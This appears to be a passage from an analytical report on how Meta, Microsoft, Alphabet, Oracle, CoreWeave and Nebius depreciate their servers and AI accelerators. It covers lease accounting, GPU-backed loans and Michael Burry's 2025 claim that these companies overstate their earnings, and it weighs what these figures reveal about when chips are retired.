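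The calculation is more useful for catching an exaggerated claim. The test described for Amazon misses fully depreciated chips because they produce no early-retirement charge, but retiring them still removes accumulated depreciation from the books. Suppose a company with Meta's accounts declared that it had retired 200,000 fully depreciated accelerators in 2025. At the price assumed earlier ($300,000 for a server with eight), they would have cost $7.5 billion, and the same amount of accumulated depreciation should have left the books. Only $4.6 billion did, for property of every kind, so the verifier would have good reason to question the claim. A false claim of 50,000 accelerators would need only $1.9 billion and could pass unnoticed. The two tests work best together, since chips too new to show up in the accumulated depreciation test should show up in the Amazon test as a loss or as proceeds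 from a sale.

### Zuckerberg on fully depreciated GPUs

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on John Collison's podcast *Cheeky Pint* on 12 October 2026 that the GPUs will be fully depreciated at some point, "but we're probably still going to be using them for a while", as quoted in an essay by Patrick Feeley. He explained that computing power remains scarce and that even an H100 is worth more than it was a year earlier. H100 rents had also risen 45 percent since December, according to a figure from the investment firm Social Capital in IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*.

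According to Feeley, Zuckerberg made the remark almost as an aside while arguing for owning data centers rather than renting capacity. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg reveals uncertainty behind Meta’s $200 billion AI push* reports other parts of the interview, including his account of committing $100 billion or $200 billion to AI without knowing whether it would work. Zuckerberg has an interest in persuading investors that the hardware will keep its value.

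For the H100, the remark is a prediction, because the chip has only been available since 2022 and even the earliest ones will not be fully depreciated until 2028 on a 5.5-year schedule. Meta could already be running older GPUs past the end of their schedules, since anything it put into service before April 2021 would have been fully depreciated by the time of the interview. But in the remarks Feeley quotes, Zuckerberg doesn't say whether it is.

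Li had described five and a half years as the time before Meta would *replace* its servers. Twenty-one months later, Zuckerberg expected at least some GPUs to stay in use beyond the end of their depreciation schedules. Both could be true if Li meant an average across many kinds of server and Zuckerberg was thinking of the chips most in demand. Meta may also have changed its plans as computing power stayed scarce. Either way, 5.5 years is a poor guide to when Meta will retire a particular H100.

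The remark may also be an early sign of another change in estimate. If Meta becomes confident that it will use most of its GPUs for seven years, it should eventually lengthen their depreciation schedule. In its January 2026 outlook, Meta mentioned higher depreciation that year but no new change in useful lives. The words "probably" and "for a while" in the remark are too vague to support a numerical estimate of the next change.

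Meta also has other work for chips that it no longer needs for its newest models. In an earlier interview on *Cheeky Pint*, Li said that if Meta built more computing capacity than its new AI products required, it could use much of the surplus in its core business, for instance to improve advertising. She warned that this demand had limits, and she was talking about surplus capacity rather than old chips. But Meta could use old accelerators for the same work, which could keep them in service for years after they stopped training large models.

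Feeley himself raises the main objection, that Zuckerberg's argument depends on the shortage continuing. Newer chips do more work per watt, so an operator short of power may replace a working H100 with a newer chip. Meta could then retire chips before 5.5 years, even though Zuckerberg expected to keep them longer.

Meta's accounts should eventually help show which happened. Its spending on property rose from $27.0 billion in 2023 to $69.7 billion in 2025, so the servers reaching the end of their schedules from 2028 will have cost far more than those that left the books in 2025. If Meta retires them on time, the depreciation it removes each year should climb far enough above $4.6 billion to stand out from office closures and expired leases. If the figure stays low, Meta will probably still have most of those servers.

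## Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle: six years for servers of every kind

Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Oracle each moved to a six-year useful life for servers between July 2022 and June 2024. None publishes a separate figure for accelerators, so the six-year figure covers Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and the machines that store email.

### How each company reached six years

Microsoft finished a review of its server and network equipment in July 2022 and raised the useful life from four years to six. The change applied from the start of fiscal 2023, on 1 July 2022. According to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*, Microsoft attributed it to software investments that had made the equipment more efficient to operate and to "advances in technology". Microsoft expected the change to add about $3.7 billion to operating income in the first year.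 For a server that was then two years old, the yearly depreciation charge halved and the end of the schedule moved from mid-2024 to mid-2026.

The change also gave every server less than four years old two more years on the schedule, so no server became fully depreciated between July 2022 and June 2024. A verifier who forecast retirements from the schedule would have expected none in those two years, though Microsoft presumably kept replacing old servers.

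Alphabet extended the depreciation period for its servers from three years to four in 2021, and from four to six at the start of 2023, when it also extended the period for some network equipment from five years to six. It reported that the 2023 changes reduced that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. Oracle extended the period for its servers from four years to five in fiscal 2023, and to six at the start of fiscal 2025, in June 2024.

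Microsoft chose a six-year schedule before the AI boom began, and Alphabet did so only weeks after ChatGPT's release. At that point, their experience was mostly with ordinary servers. Oracle was already buying GPUs in large numbers when it last changed its schedule, but it had not owned many of them for long.

Microsoft still used a six-year life for servers in 2026. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June, gives servers and network equipment a life of "two to six years", the same range as in the two previous reports. That July, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, announced a longer life for buildings but did not announce a change for servers.

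### One line for every machine

The filing gives a range of two to six years without specifying which equipment gets which life, so a GPU server could be on a four-year schedule or a six-year one. Microsoft could probably even assign four years to a new generation of chips when it installed them without reporting a change in estimate, because it would have no earlier estimate for those chips to revise.

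The best evidence that Microsoft depreciates its GPUs over six years comes from its January 2026 earnings call. An analyst asked Hood how investors could be sure of earning enough from AI hardware that Microsoft depreciates over six years. In the Microsoft transcript, she answers without correcting the figure. Earlier in the call she had said "these assets depreciate over six years", but she was talking about the effect of memory prices on capital spending in general. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft has already contracted GPUs to balance costs* reported a six-year life for both servers and GPUs, which is a reasonable reading of the exchange.

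Microsoft's accounts aren't detailed enough to confirm that it uses six years for every kind of server. Its property table has a single line for "Servers, network equipment, and software", which had cost $132.8 billion in June 2025 and $215.9 billion a year later. On the average of the two, $174 billion, a six-year life would produce a charge of about $29 billion a year and a four-year life about $44 billion. Microsoft's depreciation on all its property, including buildings, was $34.3 billion, so most of the line was probably not on four years. But if 15 percent of the equipment was fully depreciated or not yet switched on, and a quarter of the rest was on four years and the remainder on six, the charge would be about $28 billion. That is too close to $29 billion for an outsider to tell whether everything was on six years.

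The calculation used for Meta's removals also works for Microsoft. Accumulated depreciation rose from $93.7 billion at the start of fiscal 2026 to $118.7 billion at the end. Microsoft charged $34.3 billion of depreciation during the year, so it removed about $9.3 billion from its books along with the assets it applied to. That is 7 percent of what Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software had cost at the start of the year, about the same share as at Meta. The $9.3 billion covers property of every kind, and it would be too low if the published charge leaves out some depreciation on leased assets. It is unlikely to include many accelerators, because Microsoft owned far fewer of them before mid-2020, and only servers bought before then were fully depreciated on a six-year schedule by the end of fiscal 2026.

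Alphabet publishes even less detail. Its property note, reproduced by edgar.tools (2026), lists $203.7 billion of "technical infrastructure" at the end of 2025, of which approximately 60 percent was servers and network equipment and the rest was data-center land, buildings and related assets. Sixty percent is about $122 billion, but if Alphabet rounds to the nearest five percentage points, the true figure could be anywhere from $117 billion to $127 billion. At the price assumed earlier, the $10 billion difference would buy about 270,000 accelerators. Alphabet gave the same 60 percent for the end of 2024, so with the same rounding, its servers and network equipment could have grown by anywhere from $28 billion to $46 billion during 2025.

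Another $78.6 billion of Alphabet's property was not yet in service at the end of 2025. If this included accelerators waiting for a building or for power, their depreciation had not started. Baker's scheme would still require a party to declare such chips, because its list covers storage facilities.

Oracle's property table is no finer, with computers, network equipment and other machinery on a single line.

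Mixing accelerators and ordinary servers in one figure matters more if they last for different lengths of time. Suppose a company spends half its server budget on accelerators, which it keeps for four years, and half on ordinary servers, which it keeps for eight. It could reasonably publish six years as the average. A verifier who applied that figure to a steadily replaced fleet of accelerators would expect a sixth of them to retire each year, when a quarter actually would. If the company instead kept accelerators for eight years and ordinary servers for four, it could publish the same average, but only an eighth of the accelerators would retire each year.

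### Microsoft's buildings: 15 years to 25

In 2026 Microsoft began depreciating its data centers and offices over 25 years instead of 15. This changed several widely reported numbers even though the buildings stayed the same, so it is a useful test of how much a change in estimate reveals about physical assets.

Hood announced the change on 29 July, as the transcript in Microsoft (2026) shows, and it took effect at the start of fiscal 2027, on 1 July. She attributed it to Microsoft's operating history and its expected use of the buildings, and said that it affected "only the timing of future depreciation". ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, wrongly placed the announcement in Microsoft's October earnings call.

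For example, the annual depreciation charge on a five-year-old data center that cost $1.5 billion falls from $100 million to $50 million, though the building and its equipment have not changed.

Hood expected only a minimal benefit to operating income in fiscal 2027. Buildings and improvements had cost $182.7 billion by June 2026, and if Microsoft owned all of them and had just finished them, the saving would be about $5 billion a year. The actual saving should be smaller because that figure includes leased data centers. Microsoft depreciates property over its useful life or the lease term, whichever is shorter, so it would still depreciate a data center on a 15-year lease over 15 years.

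The change had a larger effect on forecast capital spending. CNA's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates as cash keeps flowing from AI* (2026) reported that Microsoft lowered its forecast for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion. CFO Dive (2026) and Hood both attribute the $15 billion difference to the accounting change. Microsoft counts finance leases as capital expenditure but excludes operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rentals. Because it now assumes a longer building life, more of its future data-center leases will be classified as operating leases.

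The reason is the US accounting rules for leases. Under one of the tests, a lease is a finance lease if it covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life, which many companies take to mean at least 75 percent. That threshold is a little over 11 years for a new building with a 15-year life and almost 19 years for one with a 25-year life. The same 15-year lease on a new data center is therefore a finance lease under the old estimate but can be an operating lease under the new one.

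The size of the adjustment is plausible, though outsiders can't check the individual leases. The new life applied only to the second half of 2026, so leases worth about $7.5 billion a quarter must have changed category. Microsoft's finance leases had totaled $5.6 billion in the quarter before the change, so the company must have expected many more leases to begin. Barchart's *Microsoft’s Data Center Leases Crossed $100 Billion In Q4* (2026) reports that Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centers and with terms of one to 20 years. These are due to start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033, an average of $47 billion a year.

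Microsoft lowered its forecast by $15 billion, to $175 billion, without changing its plans. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) incorrectly described the $175 billion figure as unchanged. A verifier who attributed the reduction to cancelled chip orders would have subtracted up to 400,000 accelerators that Microsoft still intended to buy.

Microsoft lowered the forecast again in October, to $170 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). ServerNews attributes this reduction to late deliveries of AI computing capacity by some of Microsoft's outside suppliers. Only this reduction, the smaller of the two, therefore involved a change in when chips would enter service.

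### Buying some of every generation

Microsoft's executives have said more about how they buy accelerators than about when they retire them. In the January 2026 call, chief executive Satya Nadella described "aging the fleet constantly" instead of buying a lot of equipment in a single year. Microsoft adds newer hardware each year and uses software to run even the latest models on older machines. If it bought the same amount every year, retirements would also be steady, the easiest pattern for a verifier to plan around.

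Microsoft's purchases have been uneven, however. The cost of its servers, network equipment and software rose by $83 billion in fiscal 2026, so more than a third of the year-end total came from one year's net growth. On a six-year schedule, that equipment will be fully depreciated in fiscal 2032. Because the fleet has grown so quickly, retirements could bunch together, even though buying some of every generation protects Microsoft from owning too much of a single chip.

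Hood said that many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were already under contract for most of their useful life, and that in some contracts, including those with some of its largest customers, they were "sold for the entire useful life of the GPU". A paying customer is better evidence than a depreciation schedule that a chip will stay in service. Hood added that margins on such contracts improve over time as Microsoft learns to run the hardware more efficiently, which would make an old GPU more attractive to keep.

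The contracts are not public, and the average length of Microsoft's contract backlog looks short compared with a six-year server life. It was about two years in October 2025, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, then 2.5 years in January 2026 and 2.3 years in July. Hood says the average includes many three-year software subscriptions, while contracts for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, run longer. This is plausible, but outsiders can't separate the GPU contracts from the rest. OpenAI also accounted for 45 percent of the backlog in January, so much of it depends on one customer's ability to pay.

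Microsoft calls CPUs and GPUs "short-lived assets", to distinguish them from land and buildings. They made up roughly two-thirds of its capital spending in the quarter to June 2026 and about three-quarters in the following one. When an analyst asked in July what would happen if the industry overbuilt, Hood said Microsoft could slow these purchases, because the chips have relatively short lead times and it can install them late in a data center's construction. She did not discuss what would happen to the chips it already had. If Microsoft bought fewer new chips, it might keep the old ones longer, but in a glut it might switch off the ones that cost most to run.

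Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent firm that follows the company, reports that about half of Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter to September 2025 went on CPUs and GPUs, partly to replace server and networking equipment at the end of its life. Spending on replacements alone would be a useful measure of retirements, but Microsoft reported it together with spending on growth.

### What an unchanged six years rules out

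An unchanged figure is some evidence against large early retirements. Suppose Microsoft had $50 billion of two-year-old accelerators on six-year schedules and decided to retire them when they were four years old. It would have to charge the remaining $33 billion over two years instead of four, which would raise annual depreciation by $8.3 billion, or more than 5 percent of its $155 billion operating income in fiscal 2026. Microsoft would find it hard to treat this as immaterial, so it would have to disclose the effect. It disclosed no such effect, so it probably had no firm plan in mid-2026 to retire a large part of its accelerators that early.

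A smaller plan could go unnoticed because Microsoft might not report the extra charge separately. If the accelerators had cost $5 billion, enough to buy more than 130,000 at the price assumed earlier, the charge would be about $0.8 billion a year, or half a percent of operating income. Oracle earns much less than Microsoft, so a plan of the same size would be far more likely to appear in its accounts. Oracle's lower earnings also help explain why Burry's estimate of overstated earnings was so high for the company.

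The six-year figure is much less informative about chips that stay in use longer, as some of Google's TPUs have, because a company can keep using fully depreciated chips without disclosing it. A company that expected to run its accelerators for eight years should in principle lengthen the useful life it reports for them, but its auditor might well accept six as a cautious estimate. So for most of Microsoft's accelerators, six years is better read as a rough minimum than as a retirement date, and even that assumes Microsoft's plans don't change.

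## CoreWeave and Nebius: fleets made almost entirely of accelerators

CoreWeave and Nebius are specialist GPU clouds, meaning their main business is renting out accelerators. They own few ordinary servers, so the useful life they publish for their equipment is in effect a useful life for accelerators, which no hyperscaler publishes.

CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives "technology equipment" a useful life of six years, whereas Microsoft gives a range. This equipment had cost $20.9 billion by the end of 2025, or 85 percent of everything CoreWeave had in service. Nearly all the rest was software, data center equipment and improvements to leased buildings, each with its own useful life. Technology equipment includes CoreWeave's GPUs, all from Nvidia, as well as switches and some ordinary processors. CoreWeave earns little from selling the switches and processors separately. According to its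 *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), storage, CPUs, networking and software together brought in a little over $400 million a year, about 4 percent of revenue at that quarter's rate.

Fortune (2026) describes CoreWeave's $46.7 billion of property and equipment in mid-2026 as mostly GPUs. About a quarter of that total, $11.9 billion, was still under construction or waiting to enter service.

### Four, five and six years for similar chips

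CoreWeave raised the estimated useful life of its computing equipment from five years to six on 1 January 2023. It cited advances in hardware, software and data center design, much as Amazon had a year earlier. CoreWeave was founded in September 2017 and launched its cloud platform in 2020, so it can't have based the new figure on six years of running its own GPUs.

Nebius extended the depreciation period for its servers and network equipment from four years to five at the start of 2026, according to *NBIS — Earnings Review Q4 FY25*, an analysis written for investors. Depreciation and amortization equaled 76 percent of its 2025 revenue, Nebius reported, and came to $180.7 million in the fourth quarter. If that quarterly expense came entirely from servers and network equipment, the extra year would reduce it by about $36 million if the machines were all new, or $45 million if they were all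 a year old. IREN, a bitcoin miner that also rents out GPUs, uses a five-year period.

At the end of 2025, a new $300,000 server would have cost Nebius $75,000 a year in depreciation, IREN $60,000 and CoreWeave $50,000. For the fleet of 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example, a four-year life would mean 25,000 retirements a year, 50% more than a six-year life would.

Some of this spread could reflect real differences in plans. For example, a company that rents out chips on short contracts might expect to replace them sooner. But Nebius lengthened the assumed life of its chips by a year in January 2026, when the chips were the same ones it had in December. I would therefore allow for an error of at least a year in either direction when using any of these figures as a forecast, even though they describe accelerators much more directly than the hyperscalers' figures do.

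### What one year is worth to CoreWeave

CoreWeave (2026) reported depreciation and amortization of $1,393 million for the second quarter of 2026. If all of it came from equipment depreciated over six years, using a five-year schedule from the start would have raised it by a fifth, or $279 million.

That is a little too high, because the total includes other assets. Dividing the cost of each kind of equipment at the end of 2025 by its useful life (assuming five years for software and 12 for data center equipment) suggests that technology equipment accounts for about 90 percent of the depreciation. Removing the other assets and $11 million for acquired intangible assets leaves about $1,240 million, a fifth of which is roughly $250 million. A published estimate is about $240 million a quarter, and the difference is well within the uncertainty about the other equipment.

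If CoreWeave had switched to a five-year schedule in mid-2026, its depreciation expense would have risen more at first than in the long run, because a shorter life has a larger effect on older equipment, as it did at Amazon. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave's accumulated depreciation was 14 percent of the cost of its equipment in service, which on a six-year schedule means the average machine was about ten months old. For equipment of that age, the formula used for Amazon gives an increase of 24 percent, or about $300 million a quarter.

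| Second quarter of 2026 | As reported, six years | If five years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $49 million | about $300 million |
| Adjusted operating income, which leaves out stock compensation and some other costs | $128 million | a loss of about $120 million |

Adding a year to its servers' assumed life lowered CoreWeave's depreciation expense by only $20 million in 2023, when the change took effect. The change now lowers that expense by about $1 billion a year, so management has far more reason to defend it than it had to adopt it.

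CoreWeave's retirements offer almost no evidence about whether its six-year schedule is right. Its accumulated depreciation rose from $965 million to $3,384 million during 2025, and it charged $2.4 billion in depreciation that year. The method used for Meta gives removals of about zero, or at most about $30 million after allowing for rounding. At the prices assumed earlier, $30 million would represent about 800 fully depreciated accelerators, or 5,000 that were a year old, out of a fleet that could number in the hundreds of thousands. CoreWeave bought most of its older equipment in 2023 and 2024, so the first large group of chips will not reach the end of its schedule until 2029 and 2030.

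### How long customers have committed to pay

CoreWeave's contracts are better evidence of how long its chips will stay in service. Most of its revenue comes from committed contracts with initial terms of one to six years. These are typically take-or-pay, so the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. The weighted average contract length rose from four years to five during 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI committed to pay up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031 and Meta about $14.2 billion through December 2031. A chip that CoreWeave installed for Meta in early 2026 would be almost six years old when that contract ended.

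A five-year contract on new chips ends a year before the six-year depreciation schedule does. For a $300,000 server, $50,000 of the cost would still be on the books when the contract ended. CoreWeave lists this as a risk, warning that its results could suffer if it can't redeploy equipment "past their contracted life".

The contracts also don't generally tie a customer to particular machines. CoreWeave accounts for them as services rather than leases, partly because it keeps discretion over which servers it uses. Like Amazon under its OpenAI contract, CoreWeave could replace old chips partway through a contract. A verifier could use a contract to estimate how much capacity will stay in service, but not to determine which serial numbers should still be on the list.

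### Loans secured on GPUs

CoreWeave pays for much of its equipment with delayed draw term loans, which lenders commit in advance and pay out as the company buys hardware. The GPUs and the customer contracts they serve secure the loans. The table compares the final payment on several of these loans with the end of a six-year schedule. The dates for the first three loans come from the annual report, and the date for the last comes from a table Lockwood published.

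| Loan | Signed | Final payment | End of six-year schedule, if chips entered service at signing or at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | July 2023 | March 2028 | July 2029 |
| 2.0 | May 2024 | Five years after each draw | Six years after each draw |
| 3.0 | July 2025 | August 2030 | July 2031 |
| 5.5 | August 2026 | September 2031 | August 2032 |

In each case the lenders expect their money back about a year before the chips are fully depreciated, so they are not relying on the sixth year. Another loan, numbered 4.0, matures in March 2032. It was not among CoreWeave's debts at the end of 2025, so its term is about six years at most.

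Even in the first five years, repayment of most of these loans depends more on the customer than on the chip. Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's chief financial officer, said in August 2026 that a typical five-year contract fully repays the debt on the equipment. If the customer pays, the lender recovers its money even if the chip is worthless afterwards.

Loan 5.5 is more informative because it was CoreWeave's first to include shorter customer contracts. If some of those contracts last two or three years, CoreWeave will have to rent out the same chips again to repay the loan from their earnings. The lenders agreed to this, but at a higher interest rate. Lockwood gives the rate as 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate, compared with 2.25 points for loan 4.0, which finances GPUs for a single customer contract. Some of the difference probably reflects doubt about what older chips will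 earn, but the customers' ability to pay also matters, and Agrawal said loan 5.5 was priced in an unusually bad week for credit markets.

Lenders can often rely on more than the chips for repayment, too. CoreWeave itself guaranteed the loans it had taken out by the end of 2025. At the end of June 2026, about $31 billion of its $35 billion of debt was recourse debt, which gives lenders a claim on more than the assets they financed.

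The loan terms also make it harder for chips to leave CoreWeave's fleet unnoticed. They restrict the company's freedom to sell assets and require it to use the proceeds of certain sales to repay the loans early. Lenders therefore have their own reasons to track the hardware. If a party to an agreement claimed that a GPU cloud had scrapped thousands of chips while they were still security for a loan, the verifier could ask what the lenders had been told.

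### Renting out old chips again

CoreWeave's management says demand for old chips is strong. In August 2026, chief executive Michael Intrator told investors that pricing for earlier generations was "at or above where it was years ago". Agrawal cited a new contract for A100s, an accelerator Nvidia introduced in 2020. The contract runs into 2029.

When an analyst asked about renewals, Agrawal compared the prices of older chips with those of about a year earlier. This is a weaker claim than Intrator's, because prices could match those of mid-2025 and still be well below what the first customers paid. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that rents for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had fallen dramatically over the previous year. The general direction is plausible, since market rents for the H100 also rose in 2026, but CoreWeave did not give the price of the A100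 contract or the number of chips in it.

The contract also doesn't prove that CoreWeave will use those A100s for nine years. Nine years is the age of the design, and the chips themselves may be newer. CoreWeave was still a small company before 2023, and an A100 it put into service in March 2023 would not be fully depreciated until March 2029. Chips put into service earlier could still be under contract after they are fully depreciated. The contract does show that at least one customer expects a chip designed in 2020 to be worth paying for in 2029, though it is only one contract.

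Few other chips have been tested in this way. Agrawal described the capacity coming up for renewal as "a very limited part of our fleet", and demand was strong enough in July 2026 for CoreWeave to raise prices by about 25 percent. Far more chips will reach the end of their contracts around 2030, when the market may be weaker.

CoreWeave can also use chips that come off contract for managed inference, a service in which it runs customers' models itself and charges for the output. It expects this business to be bringing in at least $250 million a year by the end of 2026. Managed inference could keep old accelerators in use for years, but a verifier would have no long contract to consult.

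### Nvidia's residual-value guarantees

Nvidia guarantees the residual value of chips in some financings, which means it covers the shortfall if the used chips are worth less than an agreed amount on an agreed date. That amount and date matter most for predicting when the chips will be retired, but we can't infer either just from knowing that a guarantee exists.

Suppose Nvidia guaranteed that a $300,000 server would be worth $60,000 after five years. The server's net book value on a six-year schedule would be $50,000 by then, so the guarantee would support the schedule. A guarantee of $60,000 after three years would not, because the net book value would still be $150,000.

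Even a generous guarantee would be less convincing from Nvidia than from an insurer. Nvidia profits from the original sale, so it could expect to lose money on the guarantee and still offer it, in effect as a discount. But Nvidia also knows its plans for new chips better than anyone, and those plans will strongly affect what the old ones are worth.

Chips might also change hands around a guarantee date, if the owner has to sell them to establish their value or can hand them over to Nvidia. The verifier should then expect new owners on the list, not necessarily retirements.

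### Who gains from a long life, and who pays for a mistake

Everyone involved in these financings has some reason to favor a long useful life. A longer life lets CoreWeave report smaller losses. Fortune reported that the terms of its debt make its payments rise when depreciation rises, so shortening the life could cost it cash as well as reported profit. Some analysts at the time thought a more honest schedule would write off the chips over three years instead of six. Lenders that have already advanced money benefit if buyers and other lenders believe the collateral will hold its value. Nvidia can sell more chips, at higher prices, if customers and banks expect them to last, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed a life of eight years. But Nvidia also has a reason to favor shorter lives, because chips that last longer need replacing less often.

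The contracts are still better evidence than the depreciation schedule because they put customers' and lenders' money at risk. A customer that signs a take-or-pay contract until 2031 has to keep paying even if the chips become obsolete in 2028, so it has reason to bargain for a shorter term. A lender that is too optimistic about old chips may not be repaid. If CoreWeave's six-year estimate is too long, the direct consequence is a larger accounting charge later.

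This argument depends on the customers' ability to pay. Microsoft provided 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and can easily afford its commitments, but an AI company that depends on raising new money might not be able to. If enough customers failed to pay, CoreWeave could default, and its lenders could then take over the subsidiaries that hold the equipment. Thousands of chips might change owners without being moved, and the new owners would decide whether to keep running them.

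## The dispute of November 2025 over overstated earnings

On 10 November 2025 Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of understating their depreciation. He wrote on X that extending useful lives to raise reported profit was "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", as quoted in Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate*. He argued that the companies' purchases of Nvidia chips and servers on a two- to three-year product cycle "should not result in the extension of useful lives of compute equipment". He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. By 2028 this would overstate profit by 26.9 percent at Oracle and 20.8 percent at Meta, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*.

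Burry correctly wrote that all the hyperscalers had extended useful lives, but Amazon had gone back to five years for part of its equipment ten months before his post.

The charge is that reported profits are too high and that the chips will not last six years. A verifier cares about the second claim, which the dollar figure at first seems to support.

### Where $176 billion could come from

If a company buys $100 billion of servers, depreciating them over six years costs it $16.7 billion a year, compared with $33.3 billion a year over three years. The six-year schedule therefore lowers the annual expense by $16.7 billion for the first three years. It raises the expense by the same amount for the next three, when no expense would remain under the three-year schedule. This moves $50 billion of profit from the last three years to the first three.

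Burry's 2026–2028 window covers the early years of some servers and the late years of others. The table assumes that companies spread their purchases evenly over each year.

| Year in which companies buy $100 billion of servers | Effect on 2026–2028 depreciation of using six years instead of three |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $8.3 billion more |
| 2021 | $25.0 billion more |
| 2022 | $41.7 billion more |
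| 2023 | $33.3 billion more |
| 2024 | none |
| 2025 | $33.3 billion less |
| 2026 | $41.7 billion less |
| 2027 | $25.0 billion less |
| 2028 | $8.3 billion less |

The effects add up to zero. A company that spent the same amount every year would therefore report the same depreciation for 2026–2028 on either schedule, and any understatement comes from growth in purchases.

If only new purchases count, companies would have to buy about $235 billion of servers in each of the three years to produce Burry's $176 billion. That is a reasonable assumption. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held nine days after Burry's post, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend roughly $600 billion on capital projects in 2026. Servers would need to make up only 39 percent of that, and Microsoft was putting half or more of its own capital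 spending into CPUs and GPUs. The newsletter writer Friedman reached a similar result, estimating that more than $600 billion of GPU purchases over a few years would lead to $50–60 billion of understated depreciation annually.

The estimate is much more sensitive to how long the servers really last. The next table keeps purchases at $235 billion a year.

| If the servers really last | A six-year schedule misstates 2026–2028 depreciation by |
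|---|---|
| Two years | $293 billion too little |
| Three years | $176 billion too little |
| Four years | $88 billion too little |
| Five years | $35 billion too little |
| Six years | nothing |
| Eight years | $44 billion too much |

Burry's $176 billion is therefore roughly the dollar effect of assuming a three-year life. It shows how much money depends on how long chips last, but it is not independent evidence that they last three years.

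His percentage for Meta is also plausible if you accept a three-year server life. Meta's net income in 2025 was $60.5 billion. For that to be 20.8 percent too high, a shorter schedule would have to remove about $10.4 billion of it. Judging by the effect of Meta's own change in 2025, that would take about $11.7 billion of extra depreciation. Depreciating $100 billion of new servers over 5.5 years instead of three lowers the annual charge by $15.2 billion, so Meta would need about $77 billion of servers less than three years old, and more if it also had older ones. Meta could reach that before 2028 at its current rate of spending, though its profit would probably have grown by then too.

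### From product cycle to useful life

The product cycle, the time between one generation of chips and the next, would determine how long owners keep their chips only if each new generation made the old one not worth running. Owners have already paid for the old chip, so it makes sense to keep it as long as it earns more than its electricity, space and upkeep cost, unless a new chip could make better use of the same power or floor space.

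According to MBI Deep Dives' *The Depreciation Battleground*, Burry argued that older chips could become too expensive to run even if they still work. He pointed to Nvidia releasing a new generation every year, rather than every 18 to 24 months as before, and to the new chips doing more work for each dollar of running costs. Nvidia's own claims support this. In the November 2025 call, Kress said that its Blackwell chips delivered ten times the performance per watt of the H200, a chip from the previous generation, when running the AI model DeepSeek-R1. This is Nvidia's own figure for a single model, but even a threefold gain would matter to an operator short of power.

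Bitcoin mining shows that fast product cycles can make equipment obsolete this quickly. In *Depreciation*, the blogger DSHR (2025) recalls an estimate that mining machines had an economic life of 16 months because more efficient ones kept arriving. The miners depreciated them over five years, so 73 percent of the cost was still on their books after 16 months.

However, the bitcoin network pays out a set number of new coins no matter how much computing power miners add, so every new machine takes income from the older ones. An AI chip earns money from customers who want its output, so new chips reduce its income only if supply starts to catch up with demand. AI chips could then begin to age as mining machines do.

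Burry also relied on an interview in which Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he did not want to get stuck with a massive amount of a single generation of chips, because later systems would need very different power and cooling. Burry took this as a sign that Microsoft's six-year schedule was a fiction. MBI Deep Dives instead reads it as ordinary caution about buying too much at once, which is also how Nadella described his purchasing to investors two months later. The point about power and cooling even counts slightly against early retirement, because an operator gains less from removing old chips if new systems won't fit into the building without a costly refit.

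Nvidia also keeps selling old designs after new ones arrive. Its Hopper generation brought in about $2 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025, its thirteenth quarter on sale. A Hopper chip bought that autumn would reach the end of a six-year depreciation schedule in late 2031, about nine years after the design first went on sale.

### Nvidia's reply

Kress told investors on the same call that the A100s Nvidia shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization today". Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, so none was yet six years old. She attributed the chips' continued use to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, whose updates make old chips faster.

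A few days later Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a point-by-point rebuttal of Burry and other critics, Reuters reported in *Nvidia rebuts critics in memo to analysts amid pushback campaign* (2025). According to Nenni's *Nvidia name-checks Michael Burry in secret memo*, Nvidia argued in the seven-page memo that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years based on how long the chips actually last. It added that A100s remained heavily used and kept their economic value well beyond two or three years. Burry replied that he stood by his analysis.

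In a memo passage quoted in Zitron's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, Nvidia said that some companies had lengthened useful lives because they found that GPUs stay profitable longer than first expected, often for at least six years. This explanation may fit Meta, whose chief financial officer said that its 2025 extension included AI servers. It fits Microsoft and Alphabet much less well, because both had moved to six years by January 2023. The accounting analyst Usvyatsky notes in *Depreciation of GPUs* (2025) that companies typically made these changes for servers as a class, often in data centers that ran mostly on ordinary processors. Nvidia's argument is also partly circular, since it cited its customers' schedules in a dispute over whether those schedules were right.

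The A100s are better evidence because they are actual machines of a known generation. They show that some accelerators can remain usable and worth running for more than two or three years. They don't show how long a typical one lasts, because utilization covers only the chips that are still installed. An owner that bought 10,000 A100s in 2020, scrapped 7,000 of them in 2024 and kept the other 3,000 busy around the clock would still have full utilization. Nvidia did not say how many of the A100s it sold in 2020 were still running.

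Kress also claimed that most accelerators without CUDA became obsolete within a few years. According to Fortune (2025), the research firm Alpine Macro pointed out in December that Google was still running seven- to eight-year-old TPUs, which don't use CUDA, at full utilization. This makes it more plausible that accelerators in general can last that long, but it weakens Nvidia's explanation that CUDA keeps them useful. As with the A100s, the older TPUs could be the survivors of a larger group, the rest of which Google has already retired.

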